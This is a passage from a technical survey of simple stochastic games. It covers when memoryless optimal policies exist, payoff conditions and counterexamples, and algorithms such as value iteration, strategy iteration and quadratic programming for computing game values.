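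$$v^*(s)\;\le\;\mathbb E\big[R_0+\dots+R_{n-1}\big]+\mathbb E\big[v^*(s_n)\big]\;\longrightarrow\;u_s(\sigma^*,\tau).$$

Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen use a related argument to measure how fast play must progress in Condon's form. Suppose Max follows an optimal policy from a position of positive value, and Min's strategy never lets Max win after the token has visited a position of value 0. They show that some winning play for Max then visits no position twice. If every winning play repeated a position, Min could make the same choice as before whenever the token returned to a position. Cutting the loops out of any play that Max still won would leave a winning play without repetitions, contradicting the assumption. Max could therefore never win, which contradicts the position's positive value.

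A play without repetitions passes each of the $r$ coin vertices at most once, so it has probability at least $2^{-r}$. Therefore, ending the game as a loss for Max after $i\cdot r$ coin tosses lowers the value by at most $(1-2^{-r})^i$. With five coin vertices, a limit of 730 tosses lowers the value by less than one percentage point.

### An induction on the number of choices

Zielonka proves the corresponding theorem for parity games without using discounts or fixpoints. The proof is by induction and removes one player's choices one at a time. Suppose the player Even can move from a state $s$ to $s_1$ or $s_2$. Deleting either move gives a smaller game, which by the induction hypothesis has values and an optimal policy for Even. Zielonka shows that the full game has the same values as whichever smaller game is better for Even at $s$, so Even's optimal policy in that smaller game is also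 optimal in the full game.

The two-state game illustrates the idea for total rewards. Without "pass" the values are $(1,1)$, and without "stop" they are $(0,0)$. The full game also has values $(1,1)$, so having both actions is no better for Max than having "stop" alone.

The proof must show that Even cannot gain by switching between the two moves on different visits to $s$. Zielonka shows this with a strategy for Odd, the opponent, that combines Odd's strategies from the two smaller games. In general this strategy needs memory, so the induction gives a memoryless policy only for Even. Repeating the induction on Odd's choices gives one for Odd. The proof establishes the values and the policies together, whereas an earlier proof for parity games relied on a difficult theorem about games with simultaneous moves.

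### Gillette's gap and its repair

Papers on simple stochastic games usually credit the theorem to Thomas Liggett and Steven Lippman, whose 1969 paper is about games scored by the long-run average reward. Gurvich and Miltersen fit Condon's games into that setting by letting the token stay at the 1-sink forever, with a reward of 1 for every move there and no rewards elsewhere. The long-run average is then 1 if Max wins and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability that Max wins.

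Liggett and Lippman were correcting Gillette's proof of 1957. Gillette had also passed from discounted games to undiscounted ones. For non-negative total rewards this step is easy, because removing the discount cannot lower the total. For averages it is much more delicate. A theorem of Hardy and Littlewood covers one important case. Let $r_0,r_1,r_2,\dots$ be a bounded stream of payments. If the discounted average

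$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{i\ge0}\gamma^i r_i$$

tends to a limit as $\gamma$ rises to 1, then the ordinary average of the first $n$ payments tends to the same limit as $n$ grows.

Gillette relied on a variant of this theorem. Liggett and Lippman found that the variant was wrong, as *Submixing and Shift-invariant Stochastic Games* (2014) recounts.

The difficulty is that a player with memory can produce a stream of payments whose average never settles. Suppose the payment is 1 on move 1, on moves 4 to 7, on moves 16 to 31 and so on, and 0 on all other moves. The ordinary average keeps swinging between about ⅓ and ⅔, but the discounted average stays within about 0.003 of ½ when $\gamma$ is close to 1. Gurvich and Miltersen score an unsettled average by its lower limit, here ⅓. So even if Max can guarantee about ½ in every discounted game with $\gamma$ near 1, it doesn't follow immediately that Max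 can guarantee ½ in the undiscounted game.

Sznajder and Filar (1992) later reconstructed a proof of the theorem in *Some comments on a theorem of Hardy and Littlewood*, because it was hard to find in the form used in work on stochastic games. They also gave examples or references for related cases that the theorem does not cover.

Liggett and Lippman's proof starts from Blackwell optimal policies, which remain optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. According to *Submixing and Shift-invariant Stochastic Games*, they combined these policies with Brown's uniform boundedness result. Gurvich and Miltersen built on this proof to give an explicit discount factor.

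The research report *Note: On A Proof Of Positionality Of Mean-Payoff Stochastic Games* describes a problem in Liggett and Lippman's repaired proof and gives another proof. The theorem does not depend on either, because several other proofs exist. For one player, there are proofs by martingales with elementary linear algebra, by linear programming, and by reduction to discounted games. Another approach extends the one-player result to two players.

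*On Zero-Sum Two Person Perfect Information Stochastic Games* (2023) proves that, for each starting state, the table of long-run averages for all pairs of policies has a saddle point. The policies at the saddle point may depend on the starting state, so the paper then uses results by Derman to replace them with a single pair that is optimal from every state.

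## Where the theorem extends, and where players need memory or chance

In finite turn-based games, both players also have optimal memoryless policies when plays are scored by long-run average payment instead of total reward, as Liggett and Lippman proved, or by the parity condition, as Zielonka proved. Under parity, Max wins if the lowest state number that recurs forever is even. Researchers proved most results of this kind one payoff at a time, using methods with little in common. *Two-Player Perfect-Information Shift-Invariant Submixing Stochastic Games Are Half-Positional* (Gimbert and Kelmendi, 2014) gives a test that covers several payoffs at once.

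### A test for payoffs

Suppose that every move produces a label, such as a payment or a parity number, and that a bounded function $f$ maps the infinite sequence of labels to Max's score. A play that has ended counts as staying in its last state forever.

The function is shift-invariant if the beginning of a stream never affects the score, so that $f(cu)=f(u)$ for every label $c$ and every stream $u$. To shuffle two streams $u$ and $v$, take a few labels from the front of $u$, then a few from the front of $v$, then the next few from $u$, and so on forever. The function is submixing if no shuffle $w$ scores higher than both of the streams in it:

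$$f(w)\;\le\;\max\{f(u),\,f(v)\}.$$

If a payoff meets both conditions, Max has an optimal policy in every finite turn-based game that uses it.

Parity passes the test. It is shift-invariant because the first few labels do not affect which numbers keep recurring. For shuffling, take two streams in which Max loses, with lowest recurring numbers 3 and 5. A number keeps recurring in the shuffle exactly when it keeps recurring in at least one of the two streams, so the lowest is 3 and Max loses again. The same argument works for Min with odd and even exchanged, so both players have optimal policies.

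Averages need more care, because the average so far may never settle. Suppose we score a stream by the upper limit of its average. At any point in a shuffle of $u$ and $v$, the average so far is a weighted mean of the averages so far in $u$ and $v$, so its upper limit is at most the larger of theirs, and the payoff passes. The payoff fails if we use the lower limit instead. Take the stream from Gillette's gap, whose average keeps swinging between about ⅓ and ⅔, and the same stream with 0 and 1 exchanged. Both have a lower limit of ⅓, but alternating labels from the two gives an average of ½, which is more than either lower limit.

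This failure does no harm. Under the lower limit, Min's score is the upper limit of the negated payments, so the test gives Min an optimal policy. Now let Max fix a policy that is optimal for the upper limit. The test also applies to the remaining game, so Min has a best response for the lower limit that is itself a policy. With both policies fixed, the game is a Markov chain, so the averages converge with probability 1 and the two limits agree. Max's policy therefore guarantees the same amount under both scores. The same argument works with the players' roles reversed, so both players have optimal policies whichever limit we use.

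The proof is by induction on Max's choices, like Zielonka's. It cuts a play at each visit to a state $s$ where Max has two actions, and sorts the pieces into two piles by the action Max chose there. The pieces in each pile join into a play of a smaller game where Max has only that pile's action at $s$. Whenever Max picks an action, Min resumes a strategy for the matching smaller game from where it left off. If both piles grow forever, each pile's payoff is at most the value of its smaller game, up to a small error. The whole play is a shuffle of the two, so Max gains nothing by switching between the actions. This argument requires Min's strategies to stay nearly optimal after every history. Gimbert and Kelmendi prove that both players have such strategies whenever the payoff is shift-invariant.

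A payoff can fail the test and still give both players optimal policies. Total reward is not shift-invariant, because removing the first reward changes the total. In *One-Counter Stochastic Games*, Brázdil, Brožek and Etessami (2010) study a payoff that passes for only one player. Each move adds −1, 0 or 1 to a running total, and one player wants the total to fall below every bound. This player's payoff is submixing, because if two streams each stay above some bound, so does every shuffle of them. The opponent's payoff is not submixing. A total that swings ever wider between positive and negative numbers falls below every bound, and so does its mirror image, but if we alternate their steps, they cancel. Brázdil and colleagues nevertheless prove that both players have optimal policies.

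For some payoffs, Max has an optimal policy in every game Max plays alone, but not in every game against Min. Gimbert and Kelmendi give an example in which Max loses only if the labels eventually follow the pattern $ab^2ab^4ab^6\dots$, with two more $b$'s each time. Playing alone, Max wins with probability 1 by following any policy, because a finite Markov chain has probability 0 of producing a pattern that keeps growing. But in a certain two-player game, Min can produce the pattern against every policy of Max's by counting. Max can prevent this by using memory or by randomising. By a theorem of Gimbert and Zielonka, which Brázdil and colleagues use, if Max and Min each have optimal policies in every game they play alone with a given payoff, both also have them when they play each other.

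### A deadline

Each of the following games breaks one of the theorem's assumptions. In the first, time is limited and Max owns a single state with two actions. "Gamble" wins with probability ½ and otherwise loses. "Try" wins with probability ⅓ and otherwise returns the token to the state. Without a deadline, Max wins with probability 1 by always choosing "Try".

With one move left, Max should gamble, because ½ is more than ⅓. With two moves left, Max should try, then gamble if the token comes back, which wins with probability

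$$\tfrac13+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac23.$$

No policy does as well. Always gambling wins with probability ½, and always trying wins with probability 5/9. Randomising without memory barely helps. If Max gambles with probability $p$ at each move, the chance of winning within two moves is $\tfrac59+\tfrac{p}{18}-\tfrac{p^2}{9}$, which reaches its maximum of 9/16 at $p=\tfrac14$.

The theorem applies to a game with a deadline of $n$ moves if we treat each combination of a state and a number of moves left as a separate state. The resulting game has $n$ times as many states as the original.

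### Infinitely many states

In one game with infinitely many states, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, Max owns every state. At state $n$, Max can either stop, which wins with probability $1-1/n$ and otherwise loses, or move to state $n+1$. Max can make the probability of winning as close to 1 as desired by moving to a large enough $n$ before stopping, so every state has value 1.

No strategy attains this value, with or without memory. If a strategy cashes in with positive probability, Max has some chance of losing, and otherwise Max never wins. Moving on is the only greedy action at every state, but Max never wins by always moving on. The proof for finite games relied on some policy being optimal for infinitely many discount factors in a sequence rising to 1. Here the best policy from state 1 cashes in later and later as the discount factor rises, so no policy has to be optimal more than once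 in the sequence.

Policies still come arbitrarily close to the value in this game. *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1969 result of Ornstein's that covers every game in which Max plays alone and tries to reach a target, as long as the states can be numbered in this way. For any given distance above zero, a single policy comes within that distance of the value from every start. If Max has an optimal strategy, some policy is optimal too.

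This changes when there is an opponent. Kiefer and colleagues describe a turn-based game in which Max has an optimal strategy but none that is memoryless. In the following version, which has explicit numbers, Min owns the states $u_1,u_2,\dots$ and Max owns $s_1,s_2,\dots$.

| State | Action | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| $u_i$ (Min) | hand over | token goes to $s_i$ |
| $u_i$ (Min) | draw | token goes to $s_i$ with probability ½; Max loses with probability $3/2^{i+2}$; otherwise Max wins |
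| $s_i$ (Max) | cash in | Max loses with probability $1/2^i$, otherwise wins |
| $s_i$ (Max) | move on | token goes to $u_{i+1}$ |

When both play well, Min always draws and Max always moves on. Max then loses with probability $1/2^i$ from $u_i$ and $1/2^{i+1}$ from $s_i$. If Min instead hands the token over, which Kiefer and colleagues call a "gift", Max's chance of losing halves. Max should cash in immediately after a gift and otherwise move on. Cashing in at that point raises Max's chance of losing by no more than the gift lowered it.

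With a memoryless strategy, Max must play the same way at $s_i$ whether or not Min has just made a gift. If Max never cashes in, Min can hand the token over every time, and Max never wins. If Max cashes in at some $s_i$ with positive probability, Min can always draw. The token may then reach $s_i$ without a gift, and cashing in there doubles Max's chance of losing.

A finite game has a smallest possible gift, so with probability 1 Min makes only finitely many gifts. Max can therefore make steady progress towards the target without keeping track of them.

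Max needs much less to come close to the value. Suppose both players have finitely many actions at each state, and fix a starting state and a small $\varepsilon$. For some $n$, requiring Max to win within $n$ moves lowers Max's chance of winning by less than $\varepsilon$. Now suppose that Max also loses with probability $\varepsilon/n$ at every move, which lowers the chance of winning by the deadline by at most another $\varepsilon$. Play can no longer go on forever, so Max wins if and only if Max avoids losing. A player who only has to avoid something can follow any greedy policy, as Min could in the finite proof, so Max has a policy within $2\varepsilon$ of the value.

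However, the deadline depends on the starting state, and infinitely many states may have no deadline in common. In some games, no single memoryless strategy is nearly optimal from every starting state, even if it randomises. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* proves that Max can achieve this with one bit of memory, even if Min can see the bit. The table lists how much memory is enough for Max in turn-based games with a target.

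| Max's aim | Max plays alone | Two players, finitely many actions at each state | Two players, Min may have infinitely many actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly optimal from one start | none | none | infinite |
| Nearly optimal from every start | none | one bit | infinite |
| Optimal, where possible | none | a move counter and one bit | infinite |

In the last column, even a move counter with any finite amount of secret memory may be useless. The same paper constructs a game in which Max has at most two actions at each state and can win with probability 1 from every state. But if Max uses only a move counter and finite secret memory, Min can make Max's chance of winning arbitrarily close to 0.

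### Infinite games with simple policies

Some infinite games have enough structure that even simpler policies are optimal. In *Recursive Stochastic Games with Positive Rewards*, Etessami, Wojtczak and Yannakakis (2019) study games that model computer programs whose procedures can call each other and themselves. Every step gives a positive reward, which may stand for running time. A state includes the whole stack of unfinished calls, so there are infinitely many states.

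Suppose a procedure lets Max choose between two actions. "Finish" gives 1.5 points and returns. "Work" gives 1 point and then, with probability ¼, calls the procedure twice before it returns. Otherwise it returns at once. Let $x$ be the value of one call. Each further call is worth $x$ again, so

$$x=\max\big(1.5,\;1+\tfrac14\cdot2x\big).$$

The solution is $x=2$, and Max should always work. With $k$ calls waiting, Max can expect $2k$ points. The best action does not depend on $k$, so one equation solves a game with infinitely many states.

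The general theorem gives both players optimal policies that depend only on the current position in the current procedure. The players can ignore the history and the stack, even though the stack is part of the state. The values are the least solution of a finite system of equations, and each is a fraction or infinity. A value can be infinite even when play ends with probability 1. For example, if "work" made two calls with probability ½, the calls would run out with probability 1, but the expected total would be infinite because its equation would be $x=1+x$, which no finite number satisfies.

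The result needs two restrictions. First, rewards must be positive. If some are 0, the value can be 0 or infinite depending on the order in which the program handles its unfinished calls. Second, each procedure must have only one way to return, so that it cannot report a result to its caller. If it can return in several ways, the choice inside a call can depend on what the caller will do next. Etessami and colleagues prove that in this case, even with one player, no algorithm can always decide whether the best total is infinite.

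The one-counter games of Brázdil and colleagues lie between these extremes. Each is a finite game with a counter that changes by at most 1 per move, and Max wins if the counter reaches 0. If Max can win with probability arbitrarily close to 1, some policy that ignores the counter wins with probability 1. If the value is below 1, an optimal strategy may have to choose different actions at the same position for arbitrarily large counter values. Such a strategy depends only on the current position and counter value, but no finite list of actions describes it.

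### Simultaneous moves

In the coin-matching game, Max can guarantee a ½ chance of winning by showing each side with probability ½. But if play can continue after a round, Max may have no optimal strategy, even a randomised one.

The standard example is the snowball game, which goes back to Hugh Everett's work of 1957. Max hides behind a bush and wants to get home, and Min has one snowball. In each round, Max hides or runs while Min waits or throws. A throw hits Max only if Max is running. Max gets home if Max runs while Min waits, or if Min throws while Max hides. If Max hides and Min waits, they play another round.

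Suppose Max runs with probability $\varepsilon$ in every round and Min throws with probability $x$. Max's chance $P$ of getting home satisfies

$$P=\varepsilon(1-x)+(1-\varepsilon)x+(1-\varepsilon)(1-x)P,$$

which gives

$$P=1-\frac{x\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+x(1-\varepsilon)}\;\ge\;1-\varepsilon.$$

Max can therefore get home with any probability below 1, so the value is 1, but Max cannot attain it. If Max never runs, Min can wait forever. If Max runs with positive probability in some round, Min can throw in that round and may hit.

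Working backwards from a deadline shows why Max has no optimal strategy without one. With $n$ rounds left, Max should run with probability $1/(n+1)$, and he gets home with probability $n/(n+1)$. As $n$ grows, the probability of getting home approaches 1 and the probability of running approaches 0. In the limit, the only greedy choice is never to run, so Max never gets home.

Memory would not help Max in finite games with simultaneous moves and a target. Both players have nearly optimal strategies that randomise but ignore the past, and Min has an optimal one. Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux proved that if Max has an optimal strategy, some optimal strategy is memoryless. Kiefer and colleagues gave a simpler proof and a single memoryless strategy that is optimal wherever Max can play optimally and nearly optimal everywhere else.

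If the numbers in a turn-based game's rules are rational, its finite values are rational too, but Zielonka notes that this can fail when the players move simultaneously. Suppose that after each quiet round of the snowball game, night falls with probability ½ and Max loses. The value $v$ then satisfies $v=1/(2-v/2)$, so it is $2-\sqrt2$, or about 0.59. Max has an optimal strategy, which is to run with probability $\sqrt2-1$.

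Strategies may also need extremely small probabilities. Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, recall that some games require probabilities doubly exponentially small in the size of the game. For example, $2^{-2^{20}}$ has more than 300,000 zeros after the decimal point. Writing down a nearly optimal strategy can therefore take exponential space. They nevertheless prove that approximate values always have short certificates that a computer can check in polynomial time. Earlier methods needed a far more powerful checker. Comparing the exact value with a given number is at least as hard as deciding whether a short sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications produces a positive number, a problem with no known fast algorithm.

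These certificates also cover games scored by the long-run average, although nearly optimal strategies in those games may need infinite memory.

### Several goals at once

A player with two goals may have to divide time between them. Suppose Max owns one state with two actions, both of which return the token to it. One action adds 3 points to the first score and subtracts 1 from the second, and the other subtracts 1 from the first and adds 3 to the second. Max wins if the long-run average per move is above 0 on both scores. A policy that always picks the same action loses, because one score then averages −1 per move. Alternating between the actions averages 1 on both, so Max wins. This payoff is therefore not submixing, since interleaving two losing reward sequences can produce a winning one.

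A fair coin would replace memory here, because choosing each action with probability 1/2 gives the same averages with probability 1. Chatterjee and Doyen (2016), in *Perfect-Information Stochastic Games with Generalized Mean-Payoff Objectives*, prove that for a player without an opponent, if any finite-memory strategy reaches the required averages with a given probability, some memoryless randomised strategy does too. Against an opponent, Max may need a number of memory modes exponential in the size of the game, even with randomisation, and that many are always enough.

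Min needs neither memory nor randomisation against such strategies. Min wins if at least one account fails. If we score averages by their lower limit and both accounts succeed in each of two streams, both also succeed in every shuffle of those streams. The payoff is therefore submixing from Min's side.

Infinite memory can achieve more than finite memory. Suppose Max can stay at one state and earn 2 points per move on the first account, stay at another and earn 2 points per move on the second, or use a move to switch between them and earn nothing. Max needs an average of at least 1 on both accounts. With finite memory, Max either switches for a fixed share of the time, which brings the sum of the averages below 2, or eventually stays at one state, which brings the other account's average to 0. With infinite memory, Max can make the stays longer and longer, for 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 moves and so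 on. The share of time spent switching then shrinks to 0, and both averages reach 1.

Memory also becomes necessary if one of the goals is a rule that every possible play must obey, even plays of probability 0. *Attaining Optimal Values under Sure Constraints* (Yamauchi and Tei, 2026) gives a small example. Max can stay put or try to reach a target, and each try succeeds with probability ½ when Min plays well. The rule forbids trying forever. Always trying breaks the rule on the play where every try fails, which has probability 0, and always staying put never wins. Max can instead try $N$ times and then give up, which wins with probability $1-2^{-N}$. Since $N$ can be as large as Max likes, the value is 1, but no permitted strategy attains it.

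In other games with hard rules, Max can attain the value with finite memory. Yamauchi and Tei show that the amount of memory needed can depend on the exact probabilities as well as the number of states. Their bound grows in proportion to the product of the denominators in the rules, and some games with as few as six states need memory that grows this fast.

A limited supply of energy has a similar effect. *Simple Stochastic Games with Almost-Sure Energy-Parity Objectives are in NP and coNP* (Mayr, Schewe and colleagues, 2021) studies games in which Max must satisfy a parity condition while a store of energy never falls below 0. In one example, Max can go left, where each round adds a unit of energy with probability ⅔ and removes one with probability ⅓. Starting from energy $n\ge3$, the store ever falls to 2 with probability $1/2^{n-2}$, so always going left risks running out. If Max goes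 right, Min can either return the token with the energy unchanged or add a unit but show the number 1, which is bad for Max if it keeps recurring.

Max wins with probability 1 from an energy of 2 by going right at 2 and left above it. Each time Max returns to the left, the energy has at least an even chance of never falling to 2 again, so with probability 1 the bad number appears only finitely often. The correct action depends on the energy level, which is a sum over the whole past and has no upper limit. In some games of this kind, Max cannot win with probability 1 using finite memory, even without an opponent.

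### More than two players

With more than two players, one player's gain need not be another's loss, so a state no longer has a single value. Researchers look instead for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Ummels and Wojtczak, in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Simple Stochastic Multiplayer Games*, proved that no algorithm can decide for every such game whether a given player wins with probability 1 in some equilibrium without randomised strategies, even if the players may use only finite memory. They left the case of randomised strategies open. The question becomes decidable if every player must follow a memoryless policy, but in some games this restriction removes every equilibrium in which the given player has any chance of winning.

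## Computing the value and an optimal policy

Programs solve large games by one of three methods. Value iteration repeatedly improves an estimate of the values, strategy iteration repeatedly improves a policy, and quadratic programming turns the Bellman equation into an optimisation problem.

### Value iteration and when to stop

Value iteration applies the Bellman operator repeatedly, starting from 0 at every state. In the two-state game, this gives the exact values after two rounds. In many games, the numbers approach the values from below without reaching them, so a program needs a rule for when to stop.

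Stopping the iteration when a step changes the numbers very little can give a result far from the true value. Suppose that in each round Max wins with probability 0.001, loses with probability 0.001 and otherwise plays another round. The value is ½, because Max is as likely to win as to lose. The iteration gives 0.001 after one step and 0.001998 after two. The second step changes the number by 0.000998, so a rule with a threshold of 0.001 stops there.

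A stricter threshold reduces the error only in proportion. In this game the remaining error is always 499 times the last change, so a threshold of one in a million still leaves an error of about 0.0005. If the game were a thousand times less likely to end in each round, the factor would be about 500,000, so no single threshold is safe for all games.

Checking only the starting state is worse. If the two-state game starts at $b$, the first round leaves the number there at 0, so a program that checks only $b$ for changes reports 0, although the value is 1.

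Stopping on small changes nevertheless works well on most models that engineers have built. In *Optimistic and Topological Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games*, Azeem, Evangelidis and colleagues (2022) report accurate results on all the realistic models available to them. The rule gave wrong answers on two randomly generated games and on two that researchers had designed to be difficult.

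Running the iteration long enough also gives an estimate that can be rounded to the exact value. In Condon's form with $r$ coin vertices, the values are fractions with denominators of at most $4^r$. Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen compute an estimate that is too low by less than $2^{-4r}$, so the value is the smallest such fraction at or above the estimate. Each round of their method settles all the moves between two coin tosses at once, so only the tosses add to the number of rounds. With ten coin vertices, the method still takes about 72,000 rounds, and each further coin vertex more than doubles that number.

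### Lowering an upper bound

A second sequence that approaches the values from above would bound the error. In the slow game above, an upper bound that starts at 1 falls as the lower bound rises, and after $n$ rounds they are $0.998^n$ apart. After 3,451 rounds, the program can stop with an error guaranteed to be below 0.001.

In other games the upper bounds get stuck at a larger solution of the Bellman equation, as they do at (2, 2) in the two-state game. *Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Kelmendi, Krämer and colleagues, 2018) fixes this for games in which Max tries to reach a target. The algorithm finds sets of states where play can circle for ever. Max gains nothing by circling, and Min can keep the token in the set until Max chooses to leave. No state in the set can therefore be worth more than Max's best exit, so the algorithm lowers any larger bound to that number, a step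 called "deflating".

The same step works for the two-state game, where "pass" and "back" form a loop without rewards. Max's only other action is "stop", which is worth 1, so the bounds drop from (3, 3) to (1, 1) at once. The action "toss" does not count as an exit for Max, because Min decides whether to take it.

In larger games, states in the same set can have different values. Suppose Min owns $p$ and can move to $q$ or $r$, which belong to Max. From either of them Max can return to $p$ or leave the set. Max wins with probability 0.3 after leaving from $q$ and 0.8 after leaving from $r$. Min always moves from $p$ to $q$, so $p$ and $q$ have value 0.3 and $r$ has value 0.8. Lowering all three bounds to 0.8 is correct but leaves the bounds for $p$ and $q$ too high. The algorithm has to find the smaller set $\{p,q\}$ and lower its bounds to 0.3.

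Finding $\{p,q\}$ requires knowing that Min prefers $q$ to $r$, which depends on the values that the algorithm is trying to compute. Kelmendi and colleagues use the current lower bounds to guess which of Min's actions are bad, temporarily delete those actions, and look for sets in which play can circle using the remaining ones. A wrong guess doesn't make the upper bounds invalid, because Max's best exit gives a valid upper bound for any such set. As the lower bounds approach the values, the guesses become good enough for the upper bounds to approach the values too.

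With only one player, a program can avoid this by merging each set into a single state, because all the states in a set have the same value. Against an opponent, merging $p$, $q$ and $r$ would give the wrong answer. If the two exits had equal values, the bounds might keep approaching those values without ever proving them equal, so the program could never determine which states to merge.

The extra work is small when a game has few such sets. In the tests by Kelmendi and colleagues, three runs on games with one set each took 8, 4 and 2 seconds, the same as ordinary value iteration in *PRISM-games*. On a model of a cloud service with 17,477 sets, the time rose from 6 seconds to 59, and deflating took over 80% of the time in the runs on this model. A variant that simulates plays and updates only the states it visits took 4 seconds on the same model and visited 570 of the 34,954 states.

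### Other ways to get an upper bound

Optimistic value iteration guesses an upper bound and then checks it. It runs ordinary value iteration until the changes fall below a threshold, adds the permitted error to every positive number, and applies the Bellman operator. If no number rises, the guess is an upper bound by the Knaster–Tarski theorem. Otherwise, value iteration continues with a smaller threshold. In the slow game, with a permitted error of 0.001, the first guess is 0.002998. The operator raises it to about 0.003992, so the check fails. The check can succeed only once the lower bound reaches 0.499, which takes 3,105 rounds. Azeem, Evangelidis and colleagues extended the method from one player to two by deflating as part of the check.

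Sound value iteration handles slow loops much better. It tracks the probability that Max has already won and the probability that play is still undecided. In the slow game these are 0.001 and 0.998 after one round. Each undecided play gets another try with the same odds, so Max's total probability of winning is

$$0.001\,(1+0.998+0.998^2+\cdots)=\frac{0.001}{1-0.998}=\frac12.$$

One round is enough. In a game with several undecided states, the program computes this quotient for each of them. The largest quotient gives an upper bound on the value of every undecided state, and the smallest gives a lower bound. Azeem, Kretinsky and Weininger (2025) adapted the method to two players and to games where play can cycle forever in *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games*. Their version needed 2 rounds on a small game with three undecided states, whereas value iteration with deflating needed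 685. Across their full set of tests, the two methods needed similar numbers of rounds.

*Widest Path Games and Maximality Inheritance in Bounded Value Iteration* (Phalakarn, Tsai and Hasuo, 2025) avoids searching for sets of states by turning the game into one without randomness, in which Max also decides where each chance move leads. The width of an action is the average of the current upper bounds at its possible next states. A path to the target is as wide as its narrowest action, and a path that never reaches the target has width 0. The new upper bound at a state is the width of the widest path that Max can guarantee from there.

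In the two-state game in Condon's form, both values are ½. The upper bounds start at 1 at $a$ and $b$ and at 0 at the 0-sink. The actions "pass" and "back" have width 1, but neither reaches the target. If Min always plays "back", Max can reach the target only through "stop", which has width ½, so the new bounds are ½ at both states. The ordinary Bellman operator would leave them at 1 forever.

### Strategy iteration

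Strategy iteration keeps a policy for Max and improves it:

1. Choose a starting policy for Max.
2. Solve Min's decision process against this policy. The resulting values are what the policy guarantees.
3. At each of Max's states, use these values to compare the actions. If another action is strictly better than the current one, switch to the best action. Otherwise keep the current one.
4. If any action changed, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

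In the two-state game, suppose Max starts with "pass". Min replies with "back", and the values are (0, 0). "Stop" is worth 1 at $a$, so Max switches to it. Min's best reply then gives values (1, 1). "Pass" is now also worth 1, which is not strictly better, so the method ends with "stop" as the optimal policy.

If Max also switched on ties, the method would replace "stop" with "pass" and the guarantee would fall from 1 to 0. The next round would restore "stop", and the method would alternate between the two forever.

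Strict switching never lowers a guarantee. To see this when all values are finite, let $g$ be the guarantees of the old policy and $h$ those of the new one, and suppose $g$ is larger than $h$ at some state. Let $D$ be the set of states where $g-h$ is largest, and let Min play an optimal policy against Max's new policy.

Max cannot have switched at a state $s$ in $D$. If Max had switched there, the new action's worth would be more than $g(s)$ under $g$ and equal to $h(s)$ under $h$, so the two worths would differ by more than $g(s)-h(s)$. But they can differ by at most the largest difference at any state, which is $g(s)-h(s)$.

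At the other states in $D$, the difference can be this large only if the next state is certain to be in $D$. So play that starts in $D$ never leaves it, and Max's old and new policies choose the same actions there. Both policies therefore yield the same total, $h$, against Min's policy. But the old policy guarantees $g$, which is larger, so $D$ cannot exist.

The guarantee strictly rises at every state where Max switches, so no policy repeats. Since Max has finitely many policies, the method ends. At the end, no action is strictly better than the current one, so $g$ solves the Bellman equation of the full game. The true values are the least solution, so $g$ is at least as large. No policy can guarantee more than the true values, so $g$ equals them.

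The argument depends on step 2 finding the true values of Min's problem. The naive linear program for Min would give (2, 2) for "pass", so "stop" would look worse and the method would end with the wrong policy. *Comparison of Algorithms for Simple Stochastic Games* avoids such problems by starting with a policy under which play cannot cycle forever. A backward search from the states where the outcome is settled finds such a policy by choosing, at each of Max's states, an action that may lead to a state already found.

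Swapping the players' roles can make strategy iteration fail, even with exact values. If Min starts with "toss", Max's best response gives (2, 2). "Back" is then also worth 2 at $b$, so Min sees no strict improvement and stops at twice the true values. Baldan and colleagues give a version of strategy iteration that approaches the values from above without getting stuck, using their test for whether a fixpoint is the least one. When the test finds states whose values are justified only by one another, the method can lower those values together and continue.

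Programs also differ in how many actions they change per round. Howard's rule makes the best available switch at every state at once. According to *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm* (2026), this rule appears to perform well in practice, as the simplex method does on linear programs. The paper analyses an algorithm that makes only one switch at a time.

Step 2 can also be done in more than one way. For discounted games, *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses an inner loop that improves Min's reply until it is exactly optimal. A program can also run value iteration on Min's problem and stop early, once the lower bound for one of Max's actions exceeds the upper bounds for all the others, because it only has to identify Max's best action.

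### Quadratic programming

A linear program cannot express that $v(s)$ must equal one action's worth *or* another's, but a product can. Write $q_\alpha(s)$ for the worth of action $\alpha$ at $s$, which is its reward plus the average of $v$ over the next states. If every state has two actions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the program is

$$\begin{aligned}\text{minimise}\quad & \sum_s \big(v(s)-q_\alpha(s)\big)\big(v(s)-q_\beta(s)\big)\\ \text{subject to}\quad & v(s)\ge q_\alpha(s),\; v(s)\ge q_\beta(s)\quad\text{at Max's states,}\\ & v(s)\le q_\alpha(s),\; v(s)\le q_\beta(s)\quad\text{at Min's states.}\end{aligned}$$

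The constraints ensure that the two factors at a state never have opposite signs, so no product is negative. The sum is therefore 0 exactly when, at every state, at least one factor is 0. In that case $v(s)$ equals the larger worth at each of Max's states and the smaller at each of Min's, which is the Bellman equation.

The program finds the values only if the equation has a single solution. For the two-state game the sum is

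$$\big(v(a)-1\big)\big(v(a)-v(b)\big)+\big(v(b)-v(a)\big)\big(v(b)-1-\tfrac12v(a)\big).$$

It is 0 at (1, 1), but also at (1.5, 1.5) and (2, 2), so a solver could return any of them. Condon therefore required a stopping game, along with two actions per state and fair coins. Adding a tiny chance of ending turns any game into a stopping game, but for a game with $n$ states that chance must be below $4^{-n}$, which soon becomes too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. With 27 states it is already less than $10^{-16}$, roughly the precision of double-precision numbers.

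*Comparison of Algorithms for Simple Stochastic Games* removes these restrictions. For a state with more than two actions, the program uses a product with one factor per action. At Min's states all factors are negative or zero, so if their number is odd, the program repeats one to keep the product from being negative. For each set of states where play can cycle forever, extra constraints make the values depend on the exits from the set. If both players own states in the set, the program has to cover every pair of policies inside it, and the number of pairs can grow exponentially with the size of the set.

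### How the methods compare in practice

In the same paper, Křetínský, Ramneantu, Slivinskiy and Weininger tested 23 variants of the three methods on 34 games, which had from 19 to 480,464 states. Some games model realistic systems, such as robots moving on a grid, and others were designed to be difficult. Each run had a time limit of 15 minutes, and value iteration had to reach a precision of one in a million.

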